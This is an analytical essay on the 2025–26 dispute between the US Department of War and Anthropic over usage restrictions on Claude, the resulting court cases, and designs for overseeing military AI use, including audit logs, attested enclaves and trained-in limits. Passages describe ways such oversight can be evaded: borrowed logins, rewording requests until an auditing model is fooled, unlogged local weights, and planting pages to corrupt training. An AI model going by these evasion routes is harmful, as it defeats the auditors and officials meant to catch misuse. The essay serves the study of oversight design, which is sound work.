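The general duties on attacks apply more broadly. Commanders must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and they must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These duties bind the strike cell that ranked vehicles at the river crossing, even if it regards its model as office software. They do not specify how much checking a model's ranking needs.

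Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that point out or prioritise targets for an operator. It would therefore probably cover a ranking of vehicles produced by a missile battery's own software, but probably not the same ranking in a chat window on a staff officer's computer.

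The UN draft comes from a group of government experts who meet in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. Under the draft, states would limit an autonomous weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The wording resembles the EU AI Act's "context of use", but each state would decide which limits the context requires. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a text.

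### The Department's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's internal AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow the Department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

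Neither restriction was new, and the Department had seemed comfortable with both. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memo, which instructs officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The memo also directs the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering the refusals and filters a vendor builds into its software, as well as its contract terms. The memo gives speed as its reason, ranking the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

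Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later remarked that these threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

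Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Michael called the company an unacceptable threat in a memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here".

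Neither restriction would have stopped the strike cell, because a person there decides whether to fire. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran during the dispute. The Department also denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic had refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

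If both sides meant what they said, their dispute was over uses that neither planned. But the boundary of each restriction was uncertain, so someone would have to decide borderline cases, and an "all lawful uses" clause would leave those decisions to the Department. The limit on weapons also went beyond existing rules, because Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomous weapons without prohibiting them.

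### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Hegseth's post. Sam Altman later acknowledged that the company had "rushed" the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The published clauses allow use for all lawful purposes, within limits set by existing law and policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence oversight.

OpenAI maintains that the contract ties the Department to those rules "as they exist today". If the Department weakened Directive 3000.09 next year, the contract would still require it to follow the older version, unless the unpublished text provides otherwise.

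The first version drew protests from users, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 2 March Altman posted an amendment that, "consistent with applicable laws", bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI, the Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

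Tillipman finds two weak points in the new sentence. The opening phrase may make the ban depend on laws that the government interprets, and the word "intentionally" may exempt from the ban information that turns up by accident. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages, and the summary includes a detailed profile of an American who wrote to him. The Department could argue that the analyst never intended domestic surveillance, even if this happened every day.

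The main difference between the two companies' positions was who would interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce as the vendor, while OpenAI accepted similar limits and left their interpretation largely to the government. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater", but he wrote it within hours of losing the Department's business to OpenAI, so it is not a neutral assessment. Altman himself, though, was modest about OpenAI's influence. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and that he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them".

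### Google, xAI and the civilian agencies

Anthropic was one of several suppliers. Google and xAI had received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling in July 2025, and GenAI.mil opened that December with Google's Gemini. Hegseth's memo applied to every contract for AI services, so officials had instructions to obtain "any lawful use" terms from these companies too. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Department "We'll do whatever you want".

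One vendor's refusal may achieve little. If Google refuses to support some kind of surveillance and xAI agrees to, the Department can still carry it out, and Google loses a customer. A refusal has more effect when the company's model is much better than the alternatives, or when all the leading companies refuse the same thing.

The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause for its own contracts. The draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". Read literally, the clause could affect safeguards unrelated to war. For example, a provider that had trained its model to refuse certain questions about viruses might have to remove that refusal for any agency that asked.

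### The Department's case

A vendor that trains a model to refuse some tasks may not foresee every task a commander will need it for, so the model could refuse during an operation, when there is no time to switch to another system. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took this concern seriously, noting that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

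The other half of the argument is that elected officials decide when the country uses force, and they answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors. Amodei accepted much of this in his statement of 26 February, acknowledging that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that courts should give weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

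The argument about authority seems stronger than the one about reliability. An "all lawful uses" clause changes what the Department may do under the contract, but it does not remove a refusal that Anthropic has trained into Claude. The two contractual limits also could not have halted an operation, because Anthropic cannot technically enforce them on the Department's networks. A commander worried about refusals would learn more from testing the model on realistic tasks than from the vendor's agreement to the clause.

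### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it knows where Claude is unreliable because it trained and tested the model. Amodei told the Department that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In his email of 15 January, he said the limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how the Department runs operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

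On surveillance, Anthropic's main point was that AI makes possible ways of monitoring Americans that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, collect public posts and hold travel data, but have few staff to connect them. A model could combine these records into a profile of every person in a city. Each step might be legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent the result. Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

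The reliability argument is strong for weapons, but it should weaken as models improve, and the Department can test reliability too. The surveillance argument depends more on political judgement. Anthropic may well be right that the law is out of date, but knowing how Claude works does not give the company special authority over how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Its better claim is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to. The Department would then be free to buy elsewhere, as both courts accepted.

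### Two courts, two statutes

The Department excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The table compares the outcomes. The account of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning relies partly on extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a small legal news site.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
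|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why the Department acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| Milder measures | No sign in the record that the Department considered any | The Secretary could make "a clean break" |
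| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stands |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 law covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny its function. The D.C. majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse tasks. It had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

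The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had given heavy weight to Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models, but the D.C. majority gave it less. The majority reasoned that the Department will need new versions, since it cannot use AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. That is true, but the California court observed that the administrative record contains no explanation of why the Department's tests of each new version would fail to find hidden biases.

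The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events, and the statutes cannot explain why. The D.C. majority relied on the sequence, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years, and the Department had still given it a contract. Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Department kept negotiating. The Department acted only after he refused the clause, so the majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

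The California court gave more weight to what officials said and did around the designation. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in the post that announced it. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the formal determination. Other officials later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer and more capable model, which seems unlikely if they thought the company was a saboteur. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the reason for singling it out.

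The D.C. majority's chronology is good evidence that the refusal triggered the Department's action, but weaker evidence of why the action was so severe. A customer that cannot agree on terms normally buys elsewhere and does not forbid its other suppliers to deal with the company that turned it down. The majority answered that checking every contractor's use of Claude would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty". That reason would justify removing Claude from the Department's work, but not Hegseth's original ban on unrelated business, which the California court found he had no authority to impose.

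### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the question of free speech. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. She argued that in this context it means deliberate subversion and deceit, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

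Her reading fits the purpose of the law better. Every major provider trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any provider could qualify as a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading, and the Secretary would have discretion to decide which did. The majority's strongest reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law after using "an adversary" in the older one, and presumably meant something by the change. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling while Congress's own words described different threats.

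On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit rather than a three-judge panel. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, filed a supporting brief. They argued that the ruling applies nationwide because Congress gave this court sole jurisdiction over such exclusions (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

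The cases concern how far the Department may go against a company that refuses its demands. Neither court had to decide whether a vendor can enforce a limit on military use against the government, or who decides whether a particular use is lawful, so even a win for Anthropic would leave those questions open.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman objects to settling such questions in contracts at all. She calls the American approach "regulation by contract", in which the rules for military AI come from deals between the government and individual companies rather than from statutes. Legislators do not debate these deals, the public often cannot read them, and they bind only the parties that signed. A chief executive made the amendment on domestic surveillance public in a social media post.

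The available remedies also come too late to prevent misuse. Under the ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep performing and claim compensation afterwards. If a provider learns on Monday that the strike cell used its model in a forbidden way in a missile strike on Friday, it can complain and perhaps receive compensation in a year or two.

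Many AI deals may not be covered by the standard process for contract disputes. Press reports suggest that the Department is using "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract exempt from that process and from most other procurement rules. The parties to these agreements have only the remedies they negotiated.

A provider can threaten to end the contract, but ending it would not undo the contested use, and the government may not let the provider leave. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told them to stop. Hegseth's order banned Anthropic but also demanded that it continue its services for up to six months.

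Contracts are quick and can address the weaknesses of a particular model, while Congress may take years to act. Even a statute would not guarantee a timely remedy, because courts usually review surveillance or a strike after it has happened. But a statute would bind the Department whichever company it bought from. It would also remove the advantage a vendor gains by offering looser terms than its competitors, which no contract between two parties can do. Tillipman therefore wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. She notes that the constitutional limits on searches apply whatever a contract contains. Somebody still has to work out how they apply to a model that can read everything an agency lawfully holds.

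### Phoning the vendor for permission

Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

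Michael gave this account in a court declaration more than three months after the meeting. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The offer would also have loosened the restrictions, since the Department would have been no worse off than under a flat ban even if it never called.

Still, the idea is a useful test of case-by-case approval. A ship's crew with missiles four minutes away might want Claude to assign interceptors without waiting for a person to confirm each one, and an officer would call Anthropic for approval. Whoever answered would need a security clearance, a secure line and enough detail to understand the request, and would have perhaps a minute to decide. They would know how Claude performed in the company's tests but could not see the radar picture or the prompts. Always agreeing would avoid a delay that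 could kill sailors, but it would make the call a formality.

Anthropic cannot block a request on the Department's networks, so the call would not stop a commander determined to go ahead. It would delay only officers who chose to follow the contract.

The two sides could instead agree on exceptions before an operation. Anthropic and the Department might test Claude on missile defence for ships, approve that use under stated conditions, and leave each engagement to the officer who can see the radar. The vendor's knowledge of its model is most useful at that stage, when there is time to run more tests and argue about the results.

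Surveillance usually allows more time for approval. An agency has to plan a search of millions of Americans' records, so waiting a day would do little harm. The difficulty is deciding who should approve the search. In the United States, a special court already rules on government requests for some kinds of intelligence surveillance, and its judges, unlike a vendor's staff, have legal authority to refuse.

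## Which forms of oversight work without the provider seeing the use?

A provider that cannot see how a customer uses its model can still take some precautions in advance, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Most other checks have to come from people closer to the use: the customer's own staff, an outside auditor, or the official who approves a system before anyone relies on it. The table compares six oversight designs.

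| Design | Who knows the context | Who must be trusted | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer duties and public registers | The deployer | The deployer, to report honestly | US federal agencies outside defence |
| Versions configured for a declared use | The customer, who declares it | The customer, to keep to what it declared | Claude Gov, in part |
| Customer-held logs and an independent auditor | The customer and the auditor | The auditor and the makers of the recording equipment | Prototypes and designs |
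| Testing in the place of use | The deployer's staff and the testers | The testers and the official who approves the system | Medicine; US military tests of new Claude versions, in part |
| Limits trained into the model | Nobody needs to know it | The provider | Most commercial models |
| Separate military models | The armed forces and their supplier | The same two | Purpose-built targeting systems |

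### Duties on the deployer and public registers

A law can put the duties on the organisation that uses the model, as the EU AI Act will do for high-risk systems from December 2027. That organisation knows the context best, but outsiders have to trust it to recognise a risky use and admit to it. A public register makes this easier to check, because staff, patients or journalists can compare what an organisation has listed with what they see it doing.

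US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order. The current rules are in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office. For each use, an agency describes the problem that the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and any vendor. For a "high-impact" use in operation, it must also answer questions about testing, independent review, staff training, a fail-safe and appeals. An agency may not withhold a use from the public to avoid embarrassment. (OMB did not publish this guidance, as it had in earlier years; FedScoop obtained a copy.)

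Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the agencies' register, 445 of them high-impact. Claude appears in the register 25 times, mostly at the State Department and the health department. Anthropic could use these entries to learn something about customers whose prompts it never reads.

The entries are often incomplete. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the required risk information. The definition of high-impact has also narrowed. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, but now they flag AI only if it is the principal basis for those outcomes. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their flag between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law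 enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies could give that reason for almost any AI ranking or summary that a person looks at afterwards.

Registers can also miss high-impact uses of general-purpose models. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses in bulk, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code, which is much of what people do with these models. An agency must list a use separately once it becomes high-impact, but somebody has to notice the change. If a supervisor started using summaries of incident reports to decide which safety concerns to escalate, the register might still show only routine summarising.

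The strike cell would not appear, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt and other agencies leave out their national security systems. Congress could require a classified register for cleared inspectors, who would then at least know where to look.

### Versions configured for a declared use

A customer can tell the provider what it wants a model for, and the provider can then supply a version with refusals, standing instructions and permissions suited to that use, without having to watch the model afterwards. Claude Gov is a broad example, since Anthropic built it for national security users in general. The programmes that give vetted security workers fuller capabilities work similarly.

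Configuring the system more narrowly for each use could be more effective. The relief agency's version might read lorry positions and write to the unloading rota but have no other connections. A version for targeting might withhold each ranking until a second officer had entered separate evidence of what the vehicle was. These controls are mostly in the software around the model, so an integrator could build them without retraining the model.

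An outsider can check, without reading users' prompts, that the agreed version of a model is running. Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they have loaded, a technique called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that uses it to let customers verify which model and system prompt (the model's standing instructions) are in use. The system prompt matters because a small edit to it can greatly change a model's behaviour. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gave DefenseScoop the example of Grok, which praised Hitler after its maker, xAI, updated its system prompt.

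However, attestation cannot show what the user is doing. If the army's supply corps had a version configured for logistics, the strike cell could borrow a login to it and paste in its list of twelve vehicles. The software would still be the approved version, and the ranking would look like the ones it produces every day for fuel lorries.

### Logs that the customer keeps and an auditor reads

On the networks that run Claude Gov, a monitor already records a risk score for every prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector with the right clearance could read such records on the customer's premises and compare them with other files there. For example, the inspector might find that a user asked the model to rank several vehicles and that a missile hit one of them forty minutes later. The provider could not make that connection even if it had the prompt, which by itself looks like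 a logistics request.

Most current plans for independent auditing send auditors to the companies that develop AI models rather than the organisations that use them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of US laws and proposals focused on frontier developers. From 2028, for example, Illinois will require these companies to have annual audits for catastrophic risk. California has created an official designation for independent verifiers but does not require anyone to hire one. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed outside evaluators in their labs, but an evaluator at Anthropic has no more access to a closed military network than Anthropic does. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to work with organisations that adopt AI as well, which seems right for this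 problem.

An auditor also needs a reason to believe the log. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying", because the organisation that writes them also controls the system that could alter them. It proposes a record that is harder to change:

1. Software computes a hash of each prompt and answer. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint: if anyone changes a word of the text, the hash no longer matches.
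2. It adds the time, the device and a hash identifying the model, and a security chip signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. Software links each record to the previous one by its hash, so deleting or editing a record breaks the chain.

This protects the requests that enter the log, but it cannot show that every request was logged. *Auditor in a box* similarly distinguishes proof that a claimed activity is happening from proof that no other activity is happening.

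Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose getting closer to a complete record by putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and give the auditor only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The auditor could later pick any hash and demand the matching data, and the operator could not substitute something harmless because its hash would differ. A separate secure facility would examine the data, so the auditor would never have to read it directly.

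The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It would also need somebody to guard the building, because one cable without a device would defeat it. The researchers leave it to others to decide which uses to allow and how to deal with computers outside the monitored data centre. For example, an officer who used downloaded weights on a laptop to rank the twelve vehicles would leave no trace in the data centre's traffic.

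#### An auditor who cannot read the secrets

An army may refuse to let any outsider read its prompts. *Auditor in a box* replaces the human reader with a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The scheme is meant for providers that want to monitor customers who insist on zero data retention, but an army and an outside inspector could use it similarly. They would sign a plan fixing the questions in advance. The army would encrypt its logs, and only the program inside the trusted execution environment could decrypt them. The plan could limit each answer to yes or no. One question might be whether anyone had used the model to choose a target without a second officer's approval.

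If the program raised a false alarm, the army could submit further evidence to the sealed program without showing it to the inspector. The program would still need enough information to answer the question. A log of prompts and rankings does not record who approved a strike, so somebody would have to add records of approvals. Because the auditing model is openly available, someone who wanted to hide a use could also practise on a copy until they found wording that fooled it. A working prototype exists, but according to the paper its data are not secure and anybody can sign in as either party.

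The hardware is already in commercial use. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes products from Apple, WhatsApp and Google that rely on it to keep users' data from the companies themselves. Gloria Z thinks the biggest weakness is that outsiders have trouble inspecting the chips, which would matter a great deal to two rival states and less to a ministry auditing its own units. Researchers also disagree about whether large models can run entirely inside such hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers this impractical, while *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* sees it as becoming feasible. An auditing program may need only a modest model, so it could work even if running large ones this way is impractical.

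Cryptographers are working on proofs that rely less on special hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that older methods take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Its own method takes milliseconds because it checks a random sample of the computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also audits a sample of answers, and it needs about 1 kilobyte of stored data per token, or about 2 megabytes for a vehicle request of 2,000 tokens. Both methods establish which model produced an answer, so they would expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model. They would not reveal that an officer had used the right model to pick a target.

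#### How much an auditor has to read

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests on a network serves a forbidden purpose, and the auditor can recognise one by checking it against other records. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 3,000 is:

1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 95%

If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 requests for the same chance. It would be much quicker to start from the strikes and read the requests made in the hours before each one.

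That works only if the log contains the right details, such as who asked and when. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that evidence about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. An army would therefore have to decide what to log before its officers began using the model. A natural time to do so is when an official approves a system for classified data. *The missing component of government AI deployment trust* (2026), an opinion article from Federal News Network, recommends hardware-signed records at the same step.

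### Testing in the place of use

Medicine has the most experience with this approach. A model that reads surgical video well at one hospital may do badly at another, where the patients and procedures differ. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) therefore calls for testing models at institutions that did not supply the training data, and for recording when they fail as well as their average scores. A hospital can do both without the provider seeing any patient data.

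With a general-purpose model, the deployer first has to work out what to test. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) suggest interviewing the people who will use the system or live with its results, and turning their concerns into things that an evaluator can observe. In their example, a railway wants AI to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. A test of the model alone might show that its scores are accurate, but it wouldn't show whether busy recruiters read only the top few applications. An evaluator would have to watch the recruiters at work to find that out.

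Officers in a strike cell might treat a ranking in the same way. Testers would need to know whether the officers check the top vehicle less carefully because the model ranked it first. They would also need to know what happens when a position is an hour old or a bus has joined the column. The relief agency's job is much easier because it can compare each prediction with the lorry's actual arrival.

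To be about 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need around 3,000 cases without an error. The relief agency, at twelve lorries a day, would have 3,000 cases in 250 days. The strike cell can rehearse with its own vehicles, but it may never learn whether it identified some real targets correctly.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a test result should apply only to the model version, users and purpose that the evaluators examined, and should not transfer automatically to another workflow or a new model. This is sound, but it requires a lot of repeated testing when providers release new versions every few weeks. They add that deployers rarely get the information they need from developers to test a model where it is used.

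A provider and an auditor can test a model without revealing the model or the test questions to each other. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the provider loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted questions into sealed hardware, which releases only the result. A defence ministry could use this method to keep its test scenarios from a company that might train on them. Running a small version of Llama on the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the difference to about fivefold.

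The US Department of War already has new versions of Claude tested before it uses them, but Khlaaf doubts that it tests commercial models thoroughly enough. She told DefenseScoop that the Department had cut its operational testing office in half, and that proper assessments normally take much longer than it spent on its contracts with four AI companies. Her comments are a reason for concern, but they do not show which tests the Department skipped.

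Even a thorough test covers only the uses that somebody submits, as does a legal review of a weapon. If the purpose later changes, the testers may never hear about it.

### Limits trained into the model

A provider can also train a model to refuse a task, or leave the relevant material out of its training data. The limit then applies wherever the model is used, without anyone having to know the context, so it has to suit every context. That is much easier when the limit is on producing sexual images of children than when it is on hacking skills, which network defenders also need.

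The Chinese lab Moonshot tried such a limit with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model launched in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Refusals had not worked well in the previous model, Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

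Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. This is probably because finding flaws in programs takes much the same ability as writing or repairing programs, and Moonshot was also trying to improve the model's programming. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

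Removing the material was probably worth doing, since it may stop some attacks, but it is a weak way to enforce a limit that must hold in every context. The released model still solves four in five of the tasks, and an attacker who wants a more capable model can download DeepSeek's. The removal also restricts a hospital's security team as much as an attacker, and Moonshot cannot make an exception for the hospital or recall the weights if it decides it removed too little.

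Removing an ability from the model would not block one of the two vehicle rankings while allowing the other. Both depend on estimating arrival times, which the model does by dividing distance by speed and allowing for the road. Without that ability, it could not plan a bus timetable.

### Separate models for military work

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that military AI may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial foundation models. They think policymakers have worried too much about AI helping someone build biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about its existing military use in intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

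Part of their argument concerns personal data. Companies train commercial models on personal details that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, and the same details help an intelligence service identify and follow people. Attackers can extract some training data by prompting a model, even without access to its weights. An enemy could therefore use a widely available model against the people whose data it was trained on. The US government has restricted sales of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries, but not sales of models trained on that data.

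The risk is plausible, but the most concrete example given for it does not quite fit. Someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service, which found web pages about strangers, and a language model then picked out the strangers' names and jobs. The personal details came from those pages, so a model trained on no personal data could probably have done the same.

Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger argument about security. Military engineers normally have to trace every component of a critical system to its source. Nobody can trace all the pages behind a model trained on a large part of the web, or all the workers who rated its answers during training, and an attacker can plant pages that corrupt the model's behaviour. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

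They also point to Gospel and Lavender, Israeli targeting systems that used personal data and, they argue, contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not foundation models. The example therefore also counts against relying on separate military models, because an army can use a purpose-built system carelessly too. They concede that models built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak their training data. They don't claim to know whether such models are feasible or more accurate, and they ask governments to assess both.

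Defence users reply that commercial models are better. Hegseth praised Claude even while threatening to exclude its maker. A ministry that trained its own model from scratch would have to match companies that spend enormous sums and release improved versions every few weeks. Much of an army's staff work, such as translating and summarising, is also the same as in a civilian office.

The reply is convincing for staff work but less so for targeting. A small program could rank twelve vehicles by arrival time, and Khlaaf and colleagues note that narrow models can be more effective at a given task. It would also have an intended purpose, so lawyers could review it as part of a weapon and testers could measure its errors. Claude Gov has only some of these advantages. It is a separate version on a separate network, but if it was trained on the same data as the commercial models, that data is just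 as hard to trace.

### The two vehicle rankings under each design

The table below shows how the relief agency and the strike cell would fare. It assumes each follows the design's rules unless noted otherwise.

| Design | Relief agency | Strike cell | Who would notice the difference? | Who would act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer duties and registers | Lists a routine use, if it has to list anything | Exempt from the US register | Each deployer, about its own use | The commander, before the strike |
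| Configured versions | Gets a version for logistics | Gets a version that demands a second officer's approval | The provider or integrator, if the cell declares its purpose | The software, unless the cell borrows the logistics version |
| Customer-held logs | An auditor matches the ranking to the unloading rota | An auditor matches it to a strike | The auditor | Whoever receives the report, after the strike |
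| Testing in place | Compares predictions with arrivals | Rehearses with old positions and civilian traffic | The testers, if the cell submits the use | The approving official, before first use |
| Trained-in limits | Gets a ranking | Gets the same ranking | Nobody | Nobody |
| Separate military models | Uses a commercial model | Uses a targeting system | The supplier and the army's lawyers | They can build in checks, unless the cell opens a commercial model instead |

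Four of the designs could lead somebody to stop the strike cell in time, but only if the cell or its commander declares the purpose or follows the rules. An auditor with a complete log does not need the cell's cooperation, but will usually arrive too late to save the people in the truck. To catch an undeclared use earlier, an army could have its own officers review the log every day, or have software alert them when a logistics account asks about vehicles the army does not own.

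None of this would help much if a liaison officer passed the relief agency's ranking to the air force, which then used it in deciding on a target. The agency would have used its model exactly as it had declared, and the air force's log would contain no request to a model. The officer approving the strike would be best placed to object, but would have to ask where the ranking came from.
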